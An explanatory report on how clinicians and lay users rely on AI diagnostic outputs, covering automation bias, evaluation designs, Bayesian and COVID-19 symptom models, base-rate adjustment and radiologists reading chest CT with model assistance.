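# How clinicians and lay people use AI outputs in medical diagnosis, including COVID-19

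## How a model's output enters a diagnosis, and how its effect is measured

Diagnostic decision support software gives a person a suggested diagnosis, a probability of disease or a warning, but the person makes the decision. The user may be a radiologist reading a scan, a dispatcher taking an emergency call, or someone at home with a fever. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built models that estimated the chance of infection from symptoms or chest scans. Physicians and patients now also ask diagnostic questions of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language.

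AI assistance is appealing because diagnostic errors are common. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, cites two US estimates. Singh and colleagues put the error rate in outpatient diagnosis at 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this serious harm. A program that prompted doctors to consider those fifteen conditions at the right moment could in principle prevent a great deal of harm.

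That hope depends on the model's accuracy passing to the doctor who uses it, but a doctor can ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. An evaluation therefore has to compare the person without the model (unaided), the person with it (assisted) and the model alone. Developers usually hope for complementary performance, where the assisted person does better than both the unaided person and the model alone.

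### From complaint to diagnosis

A 58-year-old woman has a cough, a fever and growing breathlessness in a winter when COVID-19 is circulating. At home, she may enter her symptoms in an app that returns a probability of infection, or describe them to a chatbot, an LLM used through conversation. The chatbot's answer depends on what she mentions and how she words it, and it arrives in parts over several exchanges.

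When someone calls an ambulance, software may process the call while they speak. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes such a system at the Emergency Medical Dispatch Center in Copenhagen, meant to detect cardiac arrest. One model transcribes the audio, a classifier scores the text, and the dispatcher gets an alert without an explanation.

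In the clinic, a doctor who enters the woman's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may get back a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain her illness), sometimes ranked. When she has a chest CT at the hospital, the output can be a label ("COVID-19 pneumonia"), a probability, or an outline around a suspicious patch of lung. Some newer products also draft the radiologist's report. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its Breakthrough Device designation in 2026 to two such tools for chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation eases development and review but is not clearance.

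These forms differ in how much work they take to check. A radiologist can look at an outlined patch of lung and see whether anything is there. With a bare probability, there is nothing to inspect, and a fluent paragraph that ends in "pulmonary embolism" takes about as much reasoning to verify as to produce. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why assistance has helped more with finding polyps and tumours than with open-ended diagnosis. He calls this a hypothesis, which seems right, since his evidence on open-ended diagnosis came from a single trial with written cases.

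The timing of the output also affects what researchers can measure and may affect how the doctor reasons. If the doctor writes down a diagnosis before seeing the output, a researcher can count how many wrong answers the doctor then corrects and how many right answers the doctor changes to wrong ones. If the output is on the screen from the start, there is no first judgment to compare with, and the doctor's search may begin from the model's answer. Sánchez describes good practice as forming hypotheses before consulting the system, then treating its output as one item of evidence and checking any disagreement. His scheme is conceptual, and he says nobody has shown that it affects patient outcomes. The user also cannot always choose the order. In colonoscopy, the software marks possible polyps on live video while the endoscopist is looking, and the Copenhagen alert came in the middle of a call.

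### Scoring a diagnosis

Researchers judge whether a diagnosis is right by comparing it with a reference standard, the test or expert judgment that they treat as the truth. For the woman with the cough, it might be a PCR swab, which detects the virus's genetic material. For a suspicious mammogram it might be a biopsy, and for a written case it is usually the diagnosis that the case writers settled on. Errors in the reference standard affect every figure based on it. If the swab misses an infection that is visible on the CT, the radiologist who correctly diagnoses COVID-19 is marked wrong.

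Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the reader or the model correctly calls sick. Specificity is the share of healthy people correctly called healthy. Either one means little without the other, because calling everyone sick gives a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone had evaluated it independently. In an external validation that Sánchez cites, covering 38,455 hospitalizations, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 83% of hospitalizations without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. This percentage, the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate (the share of the people assessed who have the disease) as well as on the model.

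A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to have the disease. A program that assigned every patient the hospital's average rate of sepsis would be perfectly calibrated but useless at the bedside, because it would not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Researchers measure that ability, called discrimination, with the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the Epic model reached 0.63. Its users had little chance of noticing its poor performance because they saw its alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, and nobody can judge calibration from one patient.

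### Relying on a model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no prompt came. It would be an error of commission if the software wrongly labelled the woman's CT as COVID-19 and a radiologist who had been inclined towards heart failure signed off on COVID-19. If the software outlined the inflamed tissue in one lung and the radiologist overlooked a small tumour in the other, that would be an error of omission.

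The term "automation bias" grew out of aviation research, and it may overemphasize the role of automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what is called automation bias is probably ordinary deference to advice from a source that seems competent.

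Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means discounting model advice that is better than one's own judgment. The Copenhagen system is a good but imperfect example. On recorded calls, the model had significantly higher sensitivity for cardiac arrest than the dispatchers, with slightly lower specificity, and it recognized arrests faster. Hildt reports that in a later randomized trial on live calls, dispatchers who received the model's alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them.

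Nobody studied why dispatchers did not rely more on the alerts. Hildt thinks it plausible that poor training and a lack of trust in an unexplained alert played a part. She also mentions the relatively high number of false alerts, which makes it harder to fault dispatchers for relying too little on the model. Its positive predictive value was lower than their own, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to someone else. Dispatchers who learn to discount such alerts have a reason to do so, even if some patients lose their best chance of survival as a result.

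Calibrated reliance means that the user follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Model calibration, a property of the software, can help because accurate probabilities can show the user which outputs are more likely to be wrong. But a doctor cannot achieve calibrated reliance by trusting every output to the same moderate degree.

### The arithmetic of assistance

Let *m* be the model's accuracy. Let *R* be the share of final answers that are correct when the model is right, and *W* the share that are correct when the model is wrong. Then:

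assisted accuracy = *m* × *R* + (1 − *m*) × *W*

This is a weighted average over the cases that the model gets right and the cases that it gets wrong, so it holds however people decide whether to follow the model. How they decide affects the values of *R* and *W*. Someone who always follows the model has an *R* of 100% and a *W* of zero, and gets the same score as the model. Someone who always knows when to follow the model and when to overrule it has 100% for both.

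Suppose a clinician is 80% accurate unaided. With a model's assistance, she is correct in 92% of the cases where the model is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. If the model is 90% accurate, her assisted accuracy is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 86.8%, which is higher than her unaided accuracy but lower than the model's. If the model is only 70% accurate and the other two rates stay the same, her assisted accuracy is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 76.4%, which is lower than her unaided accuracy.

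| Model alone | Correct answers from cases the model gets right | Correct answers from cases the model gets wrong | Assisted accuracy | Change from 80% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.8% | 4.0% | 86.8% | +6.8 points |
| 80% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 81.6% | +1.6 points |
| 70% | 64.4% | 12.0% | 76.4% | −3.6 points |

With an 80% accurate model, she reaches 81.6%, slightly better than either achieves alone, which is called complementary performance. If *R* and *W* stay fixed, assistance lowers her accuracy when the model is less than about 77% accurate, and the model alone outperforms the pair when it is more than about 83% accurate. To beat the 90% model with the same *R*, she would have to be right in more than 72% of the cases where it is wrong, up from 40%.

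Moderate trust does not solve this. Suppose she followed the model in a fixed share *f* of cases, chosen without regard to whether it was right, and gave her own answer in the rest. Her accuracy would be *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × 80%, which cannot exceed the higher of *m* and 80%. She can beat both only by following the model more readily when it is right than when it is wrong.

A *W* of 40% in someone who is 80% accurate unaided may not mean that the model's errors misled her, because the cases it gets wrong could be hard for everyone. If she would have got only 40% of those cases right on her own, the model's errors did not lower her accuracy and there is no automation bias to explain. If she would have got 80% right, wrong advice has halved her accuracy on them. The identity gives 86.8% either way, so a researcher needs her unaided answers on the same cases to tell which is true. Shared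 difficulty is plausible in practice. According to Hildt, the model and the dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer.

The same identity holds for sensitivity if you count only the sick patients, and for specificity if you count only the healthy ones. Measuring the two separately is often wiser, because overall accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

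### Reader studies, vignette trials and trials with patients

In a reader study, clinicians all interpret the same set of images, usually with and without the model. Researchers often leave a gap between the two sessions so that the clinicians forget the cases. Because the researchers know the reference standard for each image, they can measure *R* and *W* directly and compare them with unaided answers. This makes reader studies the best way to detect automation bias.

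The weakness of a reader study is that its images often don't match the mix of cases seen in practice. Standard reading in the Swedish breast screening programme finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so sixty consecutive examinations would most likely contain none. Researchers therefore enrich the set with far more disease, or far more cases that the model gets wrong, than clinicians would see. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed sixty examinations that the researchers had enriched for errors.

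Other experimenters introduce the errors themselves. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez also appraises, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, though no product was involved. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and the experimenters made twelve of the next forty wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on those twelve.

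Twelve errors in forty is 30%, the error rate of the 70% model in the worked example. In an experiment with that error rate, assistance would appear to harm the clinician in the example. In a clinic where the model erred one time in ten, it would appear to help her, even though she used it the same way in both. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about practice from overall accuracy in an experiment with planted errors. *R* and *W* are more useful outside the experiment because anyone can put them into the identity with a real system's error rate.

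Even these two rates may differ between the experiment and the clinic. A reader who has caught several bad suggestions in an hour may grow wary of the rest, while one whose software has been right for three months may stop checking its suggestions. The experiment could therefore understate the danger of rare errors. It could also overstate the danger, because participants may take less care when their mistakes can't hurt a patient. Enrichment for disease raises a similar worry, because a radiologist who expects a cancer every few images may search differently from one who expects a cancer every two hundred.

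A vignette trial replaces the image with a written patient case and typically randomizes clinicians to work with or without the model. The format suits open-ended diagnosis, where much of the difficulty is thinking of the right disease. Blinded experts can score the reasoning as well as the final answer. However, the vignette's writer has already done much of the diagnosing by taking the history and choosing which findings to include. A chatbot given a vignette therefore gets better input than it would from a patient describing her own cough.

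The number of cases is also small. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, with 50 physicians and six cases. Another trial in Sánchez's review had 44 physicians and six cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice one group received on three of the cases. Comparing that group with physicians who saw unaltered advice can isolate the effect of bad advice, but it cannot estimate the model's net value, because no hospital would knowingly use a model that gives seriously wrong advice in half of its cases.

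A trial with patients randomizes patients, calls or whole hospitals, and clinicians use the model during their ordinary work, where it makes errors at its real rate. This is the only one of these designs that can show whether patients end up better off, but many trials measure an earlier step in care instead. Sánchez cites a trial in which four American stroke centres switched to a new system in staggered order. Software detected blocked brain arteries on CT and a messaging service alerted the team. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the new system. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a change in how quickly care was delivered, so it could not settle whether patients recovered better, and the messaging may explain some of the time saved.

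The results of patient trials are also hard to explain. The reference standard is incomplete, because doctors do not biopsy people whose scans look normal, and researchers have to wait for missed disease to surface. If the model is good, wrong advice is rare, so any estimate of *W* depends on a few cases. Sánchez adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. The evidence for benefit therefore comes from large trials and the evidence for harm from small experiments, a difference that may be partly due to how researchers have designed their studies.

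### Human review in law

American and European law both assume that a clinician can review a model's output and catch a bad one. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device on four conditions. One is that a health care professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it. The FDA's non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026 excludes software for urgent decisions from this exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly remains a device in any case. The guidance cites one source on automation bias, a 2004 paper by M.L. Cummings from an aeronautics conference. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026 open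 for comment until 19 October, changes none of this. In the European Union, the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output or stop it, and the European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to remain aware of automation bias. Neither the guidance nor the article sets a rate at which reviewers must catch wrong outputs. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, high-risk AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

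## Diagnosis as prediction from symptoms: the COVID-19 app models

Symptoms rarely prove a diagnosis, but they make some diseases more likely than others, and a program can use Bayes' theorem to calculate by how much. It multiplies the base rate of each disease by the share of patients with that disease who have the symptom, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a surgical ward admits 85 patients with appendicitis for every 149 whose abdominal pain has no apparent cause. A patient who must belong to one of these groups has a 36% chance of appendicitis. If 60% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others have a certain sign, then 51 patients with appendicitis and about 30 without it will have the sign. A patient with the sign therefore has a 63% chance of appendicitis. When there are several findings, the simplest programs repeat the multiplication for each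 one, which treats the findings as unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis.

### A Bayesian program in Leeds

The admission figures in that example come from the General Infirmary at Leeds, where Tim de Dombal and colleagues tried out a Bayesian program in 1971. It took the patient's history and physical examination findings and returned probabilities for seven common causes of acute abdominal pain, including "non-specific" pain. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), a commentary on this work, Hasman praises the team's care with the inputs. The team checked whether different clinicians recorded each item the same way and dropped the items that clinicians interpreted very differently.

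Over eleven months the team entered a registrar's first findings for 304 patients into the program. They kept the output from the surgeons so that it could not influence treatment, and the trial therefore compared the program alone with unaided clinicians. The disease that the program ranked highest matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of patients. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%, even though the clinicians often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. Surgeons who followed the program blindly would have performed six needless operations for suspected appendicitis, compared with the twenty or more they actually performed.

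In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) ran the program twice on 472 patients, once with data from 600 earlier patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. According to Hasman, it did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates.

The program was also less accurate in wider use. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied it with 16,737 patients in eight English hospitals, two of them in Leeds. By then it ran on desktop computers and drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Its leading diagnosis matched the final one in 68.2% of the cases doctors entered, or just over 70% once the researchers added the cases doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Adams and colleagues found the weaker results understandable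 because the users were more junior than the Leeds registrars. Hasman adds that hospitals with different referral policies see different mixes of disease, so one hospital's base rates can be wrong for another. Doctors in different places also understood the terms on the form differently, which he thought could make the program dangerous.

Someone also has to decide whether the program applies to a patient. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) studied 1,537 people who came to the Leeds emergency department with supposed acute abdominal pain, and had to exclude 341 of them. These patients had been in pain for more than a week, had pain incidental to some other condition, or were not in pain when they arrived.

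Even so, doctors in the eight hospitals improved. The first doctor to see each patient was right 45.6% of the time before the system was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. The later figure is close to the program's accuracy, so there is no sign of complementary performance, though the doctors' and program's figures cover different sets of cases. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

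The computer's share of the gain is harder to determine. In four of the hospitals, some doctors received only a structured form for recording their findings. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer, so the form may account for more than half of the gain. The trial also compared an earlier period with a later one, so anything else that changed in between could have contributed.

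The doctors may have been learning from the program too. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) describes a trial in which clinicians' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% during five months of working alongside the program, then fell again when the researchers withdrew its feedback. *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital* (McAdam, Brock and colleagues, 1990) reports that an early improvement among junior staff lasted for a decade in a hospital that kept the program.

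Few other hospitals adopted it. Entering a case took about five minutes, which Hasman considers far too long for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. He also doubts that clinicians consult software when they already feel sure. He cites a study in which emergency residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time.

### Two models of COVID-19

Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020) used data from far more people and predicted only one disease. Between 24 March and 21 April 2020, about 2.6 million people in Britain and the United States reported their health through a free smartphone app, the COVID Symptom Study. Only 18,401 of them had a PCR test result. Among the British users with a result, 6,452 tested positive and 9,186 tested negative. Loss of smell and taste, which the app treated as one symptom, affected 65% of those who tested positive and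 23% of those who tested negative.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to a random 80% of these British users. This method works with the log-odds of infection, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. Each finding adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, just as each finding in Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds. But a regression estimates all the weights together, so it does not count overlapping symptoms twice. Fever, for instance, went with a positive test when the researchers examined it separately, but their procedure for choosing symptoms left it out of the final formula:

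*x* = −1.32 − 0.01 × age + 0.44 × sex + 1.75 × loss of smell and taste + 0.31 × persistent cough + 0.49 × severe fatigue + 0.39 × skipped meals

probability = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

The model codes sex as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and each symptom as 1 if the person reports it and 0 otherwise. A probability above 50% counts as a predicted case. On held-out British users, sensitivity was 65%, specificity 78% and the area under the curve 0.76. Results for the American users were similar. When loss of smell and taste was left out of the model, sensitivity fell to 33%. *Wearable sensor data and self-reported symptoms for COVID-19 detection* reports an area under the curve of 0.71 for a symptoms-only model in another group, with only 54 positive users, and 0.80 when data from wearable devices were added.

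Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron (2021), in *Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms*, used Israel's national test records to build and evaluate a model that needs eight yes-or-no answers: whether the person is male, is 60 or older, has had contact with a known case, and has a cough, fever, sore throat, shortness of breath or headache. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it can pick up combinations of answers that Menni's formula cannot, but nobody could calculate its result by hand. The researchers trained it on 51,831 people tested in the last ten days of March 2020 and evaluated it on 47,401 tested the following week. The area under the curve was 0.90, and one possible cut-off gave a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%.

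Some of this apparent advantage over Menni's model comes from how officials collected the data. Of the 1,799 people recorded as having a headache, 1,731 had tested positive. Only 68 of the roughly 90,000 people who tested negative had a recorded headache, which is implausibly few. Zoabi and colleagues explain that officials recorded symptoms more thoroughly for people with positive results. A recorded headache was therefore partly a sign that the test had already come back positive, so the model's prediction would be misleading for someone with a headache and no test result. When the researchers removed the symptoms with the most lopsided reporting, the area under the curve fell to 0.86.

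Known contact with a case may have a similar problem. The records show it for 48% of people who tested positive and 1.6% of those who tested negative, and an investigation after a positive test could find contacts that nobody looked for in other people. Zoabi and colleagues do not list known contact among the biased items. Other teams used the same public records, including two that *Evaluating Time Influence over Performance of Machine-Learning-Based Diagnosis* cites, and their models would share the flaw unless the teams dropped the affected items.

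### One patient in two populations

Take the 58-year-old woman with a cough, a fever and growing breathlessness, and suppose she also reports severe fatigue and loss of smell. Menni's formula has no place for her fever or breathlessness. The rest gives:

*x* = −1.32 − 0.58 + 1.75 + 0.31 + 0.49 = 0.65

Since e^0.65 is about 1.92, her probability of infection is 1.92 / 2.92, or 66%, and the model counts her as a case.

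That figure assumes she resembles the British users with a test result, 41% of whom were infected. The formula's starting value of −1.32 reflects this base rate, so even a woman of 58 with none of the four symptoms has a predicted probability of 13%. *Using symptom-based case predictions to identify host genetic factors* describes a new formula for Lifelines, a Dutch cohort in which only 56 of 642 people with results were positive. Its starting value is −4.497, so someone with none of its symptoms has a predicted probability of 1.1%.

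If she lived somewhere with an infection rate of 1%, adjusting her score would mean subtracting the log-odds of the old base rate, ln(6,452 / 9,186) or −0.35, and adding those of the new one, ln(1 / 99) or −4.60. Her score would drop by about 4.24, from 0.65 to −3.59, and her probability of infection would fall from 66% to 2.7%. Her findings nearly triple the odds of infection in both places, but those odds start at 0.70 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

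| Share of the group infected | Woman of 58, cough only | Same woman with cough, severe fatigue and loss of smell | Highest possible score (boy of 16, all four symptoms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 17% | 66% | 87% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 23% | 51% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 8.8% |

If 1% of people are infected, nobody's estimated chance of infection can reach the 50% cut-off, so a correctly adjusted model that kept this cut-off would find no cases. But adjusting for the base rate doesn't change the order in which the formula ranks people. A health service can therefore ignore the base rate when it wants to give scarce tests to the people most likely to be infected, which is the use that Zoabi and colleagues propose, but an app that tells users their own chance of infection must account for it.

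Predictive values change with the base rate in the same way. In Menni's results, 69% of predicted cases were real in Britain but only 58% in the United States, because fewer of the American users with test results were infected. This happened even though the model's specificity was higher in the United States. *App-based symptom tracking to optimize SARS-CoV-2 testing strategy using machine learning* describes its model as competitive because 93% of its negative predictions were correct, compared with 75% and 87% for Menni's. In a population where 7% of people are infected, 93% of negative predictions would also be correct for a program that calls everyone healthy.

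Shifting the log-odds assumes that the two populations differ only in their base rate. Infected people in both populations would then report each combination of symptoms equally often, and so would uninfected people. Menni's data suggest otherwise. Among British users who answered the symptom questions, 23% of those with a negative test had lost their smell and taste, compared with 9.5% of those without a test. Tests went disproportionately to people with severe symptoms, health workers, travellers and contacts of known cases, so the uninfected people in the tested group were unusual too. If loss of smell is rarer among uninfected people outside that group, it is stronger evidence of infection there, and 2.7% may be too low. But infected people who never sought a test may have had milder symptoms, which would weaken the evidence.

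The researchers also applied the unadjusted formula to 805,753 users who had symptoms but no test. It predicted infection in 140,312 of them, or 17.4%. In the British test data, it had wrongly flagged 22% of uninfected people. At that rate it would have flagged about 177,000 of the untested users even if none had been infected. The false-alarm rate must have been lower among the untested users, which again means that more than the base rate had changed. Menni and colleagues warn that their total may be too high because of who was tested, but the total alone gives little idea of how many were infected.

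Zoabi and colleagues argue that referral bias hardly affects their data, because nearly everyone in the dataset met the official testing criteria. But those criteria included symptoms and exposure, so the people tested were still a selected group, and a model trained on them may not suit the general population.

### What the formulas leave out

Both models use data from March and April 2020, before there was a vaccine and before later variants spread. If vaccination or a new variant makes loss of smell less common in infected people, Menni's weight of 1.75 for that symptom is too high, and changing the base rate will not correct it. Even during the study, the odds ratio (the odds of a positive test with the symptom divided by the odds without it) rose among British users from 5.0 in the first period to 10.4 in the last.

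Menni and colleagues suspect that press coverage had made British users more aware of the symptom, though they saw no such trend among Americans. *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19*, a Johns Hopkins review with the same title as their paper, notes that people who had tested positive may have been more willing to report a symptom that was in the news. This possibility is hard to rule out because the app's data did not show whether symptoms came before or after the test.

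The formulas also treat an unreported symptom as an absent one. If the woman has lost her sense of smell but does not report it, her score in the tested group drops from 66% to 25%. Zoabi and colleagues acknowledge that a "no" in the Israeli records might only mean that nobody reported the symptom. They blanked out some of the negative answers as a test and still considered the results promising. An app at least asks every user the same questions, unlike a chatbot.

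A doctor also decides what to ask next, and Menni's formula could help with this when the choice is among the symptoms it includes. If the woman has reported only her cough and fatigue, the answer about smell will put her at either 25% or 66%, on different sides of the cut-off. Once she has reported the loss of smell, asking about skipped meals can only move her from 66% to 74%, so she stays above the cut-off. But the formula can't help a doctor decide to ask about a swollen calf, which might point to a blood clot in the lung, because it covers only COVID-19. A low score means that she probably doesn't have COVID-19, but it doesn't explain her breathlessness. The Leeds program covered seven diagnoses and still failed on eight of its 304 patients because their conditions were not among the seven.

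### Base rates and advice in an experiment

Menni and Zoabi evaluated their models but did not study what people did with the predictions. People often misinterpret such numbers. If 1% of women have breast cancer and a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer, but many physicians put the figure far higher, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

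von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested what happens when the model is wrong about base rates too. They recruited 46 adults in the United Kingdom, most with little medical knowledge, and asked them to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants read that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. For each patient they saw ten symptoms that did not clearly separate the diseases, chose a diagnosis, saw the model's advice and could then change their answer.

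Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two models, in random order. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on cases that were nearly 90% dengue, so the second model diagnosed dengue too often. This mismatch, called class imbalance, could arise if developers trained a tool during a dengue outbreak and then used it elsewhere. The researchers selected cases so that each model was right for exactly half of the patients. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from the kind of mistakes the models made.

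When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced model, but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. Many participants seem to have noticed that the unbalanced model kept suggesting dengue, and to have stopped following its advice even when it was right.

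The advice still influenced participants. Advice from the balanced model lowered their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced model raised them by more than half. As they saw more patients, participants using the unbalanced model also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice on each one. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the model's bias had strengthened the participants' own neglect of base rates.

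The change in reliance is the stronger result because the researchers preregistered those hypotheses and the test. They added the analysis of change over time afterwards, and they accept that anchoring, the pull of a number or answer already seen, could explain part of it. The scoring is a more serious problem. The balanced set contained the three diseases in equal proportions, so participants who believed what they had read about dengue would have misdiagnosed many of those patients. When the unbalanced model correctly suggested dengue, the researchers counted rejecting the suggestion as under-reliance, even if the participant did so because dengue is almost unknown in Europe, which is a proper use of the base rate.

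## Radiologists reading chest CT for COVID-19 with model assistance

If the 58-year-old woman goes to hospital, a CT scan can show the state of her lungs, which no symptom formula takes into account. Early in the pandemic, some places had too few PCR kits and the test missed some infections, so doctors often relied on chest CT as well. COVID-19 pneumonia typically appears as hazy patches (ground-glass opacities) near the edges of both lungs. Radiologists can usually tell this from a healthy lung, but other pneumonias, especially viral ones, can look much the same. Researchers studying whether a model could help therefore concentrated on distinguishing COVID-19 from other lung infections.

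### Six radiologists and 119 scans

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia*, collected scans from 1,186 patients, of whom 521 had a positive PCR test and 665 had pneumonia from another cause. Software isolated the lungs in each scan. A neural network then scored the slices that showed signs of pneumonia, and a smaller network combined those scores into one probability of COVID-19 per patient. The team trained the model on 830 patients, used 237 to choose between versions of it, and kept 119 for the test.

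Six radiologists, each with 10 or 20 years' experience of chest CT, classified the 119 test scans as COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They knew the patients' ages but had no other clinical information. At least a day later, they classified the same scans again in a new order, this time with the model's predictions.

| | Unaided radiologists | Assisted radiologists | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 96% |
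| Sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 95% |
| Specificity | 88% | 91% | 96% |

Over 714 readings (six radiologists each read 119 scans), errors fell from about 107 to about 71 with model assistance. But the assisted radiologists still did worse than the model alone.

The radiologists' assisted accuracy was 90% with a model that is 96% accurate, so the identity from the start of the report gives 0.96 × *R* + 0.04 × *W* = 90%, where *R* is their accuracy when the model was right and *W* is their accuracy when it was wrong. If they caught none of the model's errors, *R* was about 94%, and if they caught all of them, it was about 90%. So they gave a wrong answer in 6% to 10% of the cases that the model got right, which is under-reliance if the model was as trustworthy as its test score suggests.

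The model was wrong on only about five scans, so the rate at which radiologists were right when it was wrong could be anything from zero to 100%. This uncertainty matters little when the model is 96% accurate, but more at the 87% accuracy it had on patients from two other hospitals, whose scans the radiologists did not read. If the radiologists had been right just as often when the model was right, and just as often when it was wrong, their assisted accuracy on those patients would have been between 82% and 91%. To beat 85%, they would have needed to be right in more than about 37% of the cases where the model was wrong, and five scans are too few to tell whether they could.

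### Reading the same scans twice

Every radiologist read the scans first without the model and then with it, so any benefit from seeing a scan a second time counts towards the model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but say that only a prospective design could overcome it. That seems too pessimistic, because they could have used the same stored scans and either had half of the radiologists start with the model or had a separate group read the scans twice without it.

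The short gap between sessions makes the problem worse, though it is hard to say which way remembering the scans would bias the result. The radiologists had time to reconsider scans they had been unsure about, which would make the model look more helpful than it is, but they may also have stuck to answers they remembered, which would make it look less helpful. They received no feedback between sessions, so they could not simply have learned the right answers.

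The origins of the two patient groups are a bigger worry. Most of the COVID-19 patients were in China and had their scans between January and April 2020. Most of the others were in the United States and had theirs between 2017 and 2019. Because those scans predate the pandemic, nobody in that group can have had undetected COVID-19. But the groups differed in much besides the disease. The COVID-19 patients were 48 years old on average and the others 62, and the older group had more chronic illness. Even the radiologists, who knew the patients' ages, could have scored better than chance without finding any sign of COVID-19. Our patient is 58, so her age would make her look more like the comparison group despite her infection.

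Bai and colleagues concede that both the model and the radiologists might have detected subtle differences between countries, hospitals or scanners. Nine hospitals in Hunan and one in Rhode Island contributed COVID-19 patients, and one Hunan hospital contributed patients with other pneumonias, so the country would have been a very good but imperfect clue to the diagnosis.

### Four radiologists in China and four in Germany

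Meng, Kottlors and colleagues (2022), in *AI support for accurate and fast radiological diagnosis of COVID-19*, avoided some of these problems. They tested their model on scans from six hospitals, three in each country. Each hospital supplied 50 scans of COVID-19 and 50 of other pneumonia, so recognizing the hospital would not have helped. The model was right on 76.5% of the 600 scans, far below the 96% in Bai's study, though Meng's scans may also have been harder because they covered every stage of the illness.

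Eight radiologists read 180 of these scans, half of them COVID-19 cases, in May 2021. They read them again in September, this time seeing the model's answer before giving their own. The long gap makes memory a less likely explanation for any change, but everyone again did the unassisted reading first.

With model assistance, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.5%, slightly above the model's 80.0% on the same scans. Their average time per scan fell from 36 to 27 seconds. Out of 1,440 decisions, they called 349 "very certain", up from 229, and 96 uncertain or very uncertain, down from 254.

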